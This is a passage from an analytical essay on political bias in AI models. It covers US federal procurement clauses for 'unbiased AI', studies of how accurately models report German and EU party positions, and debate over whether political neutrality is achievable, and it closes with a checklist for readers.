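- The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) tells contracting officers to arrange for independent testing, including prompt pairs, ambiguous questions and monitoring for changes over time. Its solicitations should also set minimum accuracy thresholds, which could in principle cover party positions. A vendor that doesn't comply can lose the contract.
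- The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for much of the government, softened its wording after industry objections. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factually.
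- The Pentagon kept the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a memo of October 20, 2026, with contract templates based on the two principles. Military buyers can adapt the templates, but complying with the White House directives is mandatory.

The GSA clause took effect on October 19, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon's memo is dated October 20, so two of the government's largest buyers adopted noticeably different wording for the same policy within two days.

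Even under the softer clause, the government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases the bias of a model's output, which would be hard to do without measuring bias before and after each update. If the contractor tracks only an overall average, it could easily miss a new bias on one theme.

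An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticises the White House memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for exempting existing contracts. The first criticism seems right to the extent that an agency relies on the vendor's own documents. The second is slightly overstated, since agencies are supposed to add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Dalerci and colleagues give another reason to worry about a system built on disclosure. They checked public documentation for 39 models and found that providers described their work on reducing bias poorly.

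### Is unequal accuracy unfair?

Mixtral's accuracy on the 2024 EU and I questionnaire ranged from about 50% to 95% across political groups. Chalkidis calls this a lack of fairness because the model serves some groups better than others. Misrepresenting a party is also a form of misinformation, whatever the cause.

The main reply is that broad parties full of compromises are harder for anyone to predict, which fits Chalkidis's own results. On this view, a lower score for the CDU reflects a harder task, so it isn't a good reason to accuse the model of bias.

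The evidence suggests that difficulty explains only part of the gap. Chalkidis and Brandl also did worse on the CDU than on Die Grünen when they assigned the positions themselves, but the difference was much smaller than Llama 2's. The comparison is rough, because people may also know some parties better than others. A panel whose members mostly vote Green would make the CDU look harder than it is, so the panel should include people from across the political spectrum.

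Giving the model the right text also removes some of the difficulty. Mixtral's accuracy rose by about 15 points for parties in the conservative ECR group and by about 5 for those in the centre-right EPP once the prompt included the party's own words. If a model reports a position correctly after reading one paragraph, the position isn't inherently unpredictable, and the developer or whoever built the voting tool could have supplied that paragraph.

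Much of the disagreement goes away if blame and harm are judged separately. The difficulty of predicting the CDU's positions matters a lot when deciding whether a developer has been careless or biased, but very little to a voter who has read that the CDU opposes something it supports. Someone choosing a model for a public information service should care mainly about harm, and should reject a model that is badly wrong about one party even if every competitor is wrong about it too.

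It makes more sense to require a minimum accuracy for every party on every theme, and then examine the remaining gaps, than to aim only for equal accuracy. A developer could close Mixtral's 27-point gap between Die Grünen and the CDU by making the model worse at reporting Die Grünen's positions, which would help nobody.

A model can also admit uncertainty more often about parties that really are hard to predict. If it is right about the CDU 70% of the time and says "I'm not sure" for the rest, voters miss some information but aren't misled. If it is confidently wrong for the rest instead, the difficulty of predicting the CDU is a poor defence. A fair comparison between parties should therefore count wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty separately. A party could still have a milder complaint if the model is vague about its positions and precise about its rivals'.

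### If full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be truly neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is and bias can enter through the training data, the algorithms and the way users interact with the model. They add that complete neutrality might not be desirable. They take the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and propose eight ways to approximate it. These range from techniques for single answers, such as declining to answer or presenting several reasonable views, to having a variety of models with different leanings.

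The developers' own tests give this argument some support. Even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity don't score zero for bias under its grading rules. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. And OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so someone first has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. That decision is easy when the question is whether to raise a carbon tax, but it is itself political when the question is whether a particular immigration policy is racist.

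The approximations can also conflict. A model that declines every political question gives no opinion and treats both sides alike, but it is useless for learning about parties, and both companies count refusals against it. Presenting several views instead requires choices about how many to include, their order and how much space each gets.

Still, the argument that neutrality is impossible is much stronger for an essay on abortion, which nobody can make perfectly neutral, than for a report of a party's position. The CDU's answer to a Wahl-O-Mat statement, for example, is on record, and a model either reports it correctly or doesn't. The argument doesn't rule out a model that gets nearly all such answers right for every party, so a developer can't reasonably use it to excuse getting them wrong.

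An accuracy score depends on earlier judgements, as a defender of Fisher and colleagues could point out. Someone has to choose the statements, code evasive manifestos and decide which parties count as left-wing. This limits what any accuracy score can prove. But others can inspect these choices, and two people who disagree about them can each recalculate the score and see whether the gap remains. That is much harder to do when they disagree about tone.

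If neutrality comes in degrees, a claim about it should say how neutral the model is. "Our model is neutral" is almost impossible to check, but somebody could disprove a more specific claim, such as "Our model is within five points for left-wing and right-wing parties on each of eight themes, on 40 statements per theme."

### A checklist for the reader

- Which meaning of "neutral" does the evidence support: no opinions, equal treatment of requests, equal accuracy or errors that favour no side?
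- Did the developer test the version people actually use, with the same system prompt and web search setting, and in the reader's own country and language?
- Are there results for both sides within each theme, or only averages that could hide opposite tilts?
- How many different topics or statements are behind each theme score, and is the gap larger than chance would produce?
- Did anyone compare the model's statements about parties with documented positions, or did the grader look only at tone and balance?
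- When the model is wrong, which way do the errors point, and how often does it admit that it isn't sure?
- Who graded the answers, and did people from different political sides check a sample?
- How well do informed people do on the same questions about the same parties?
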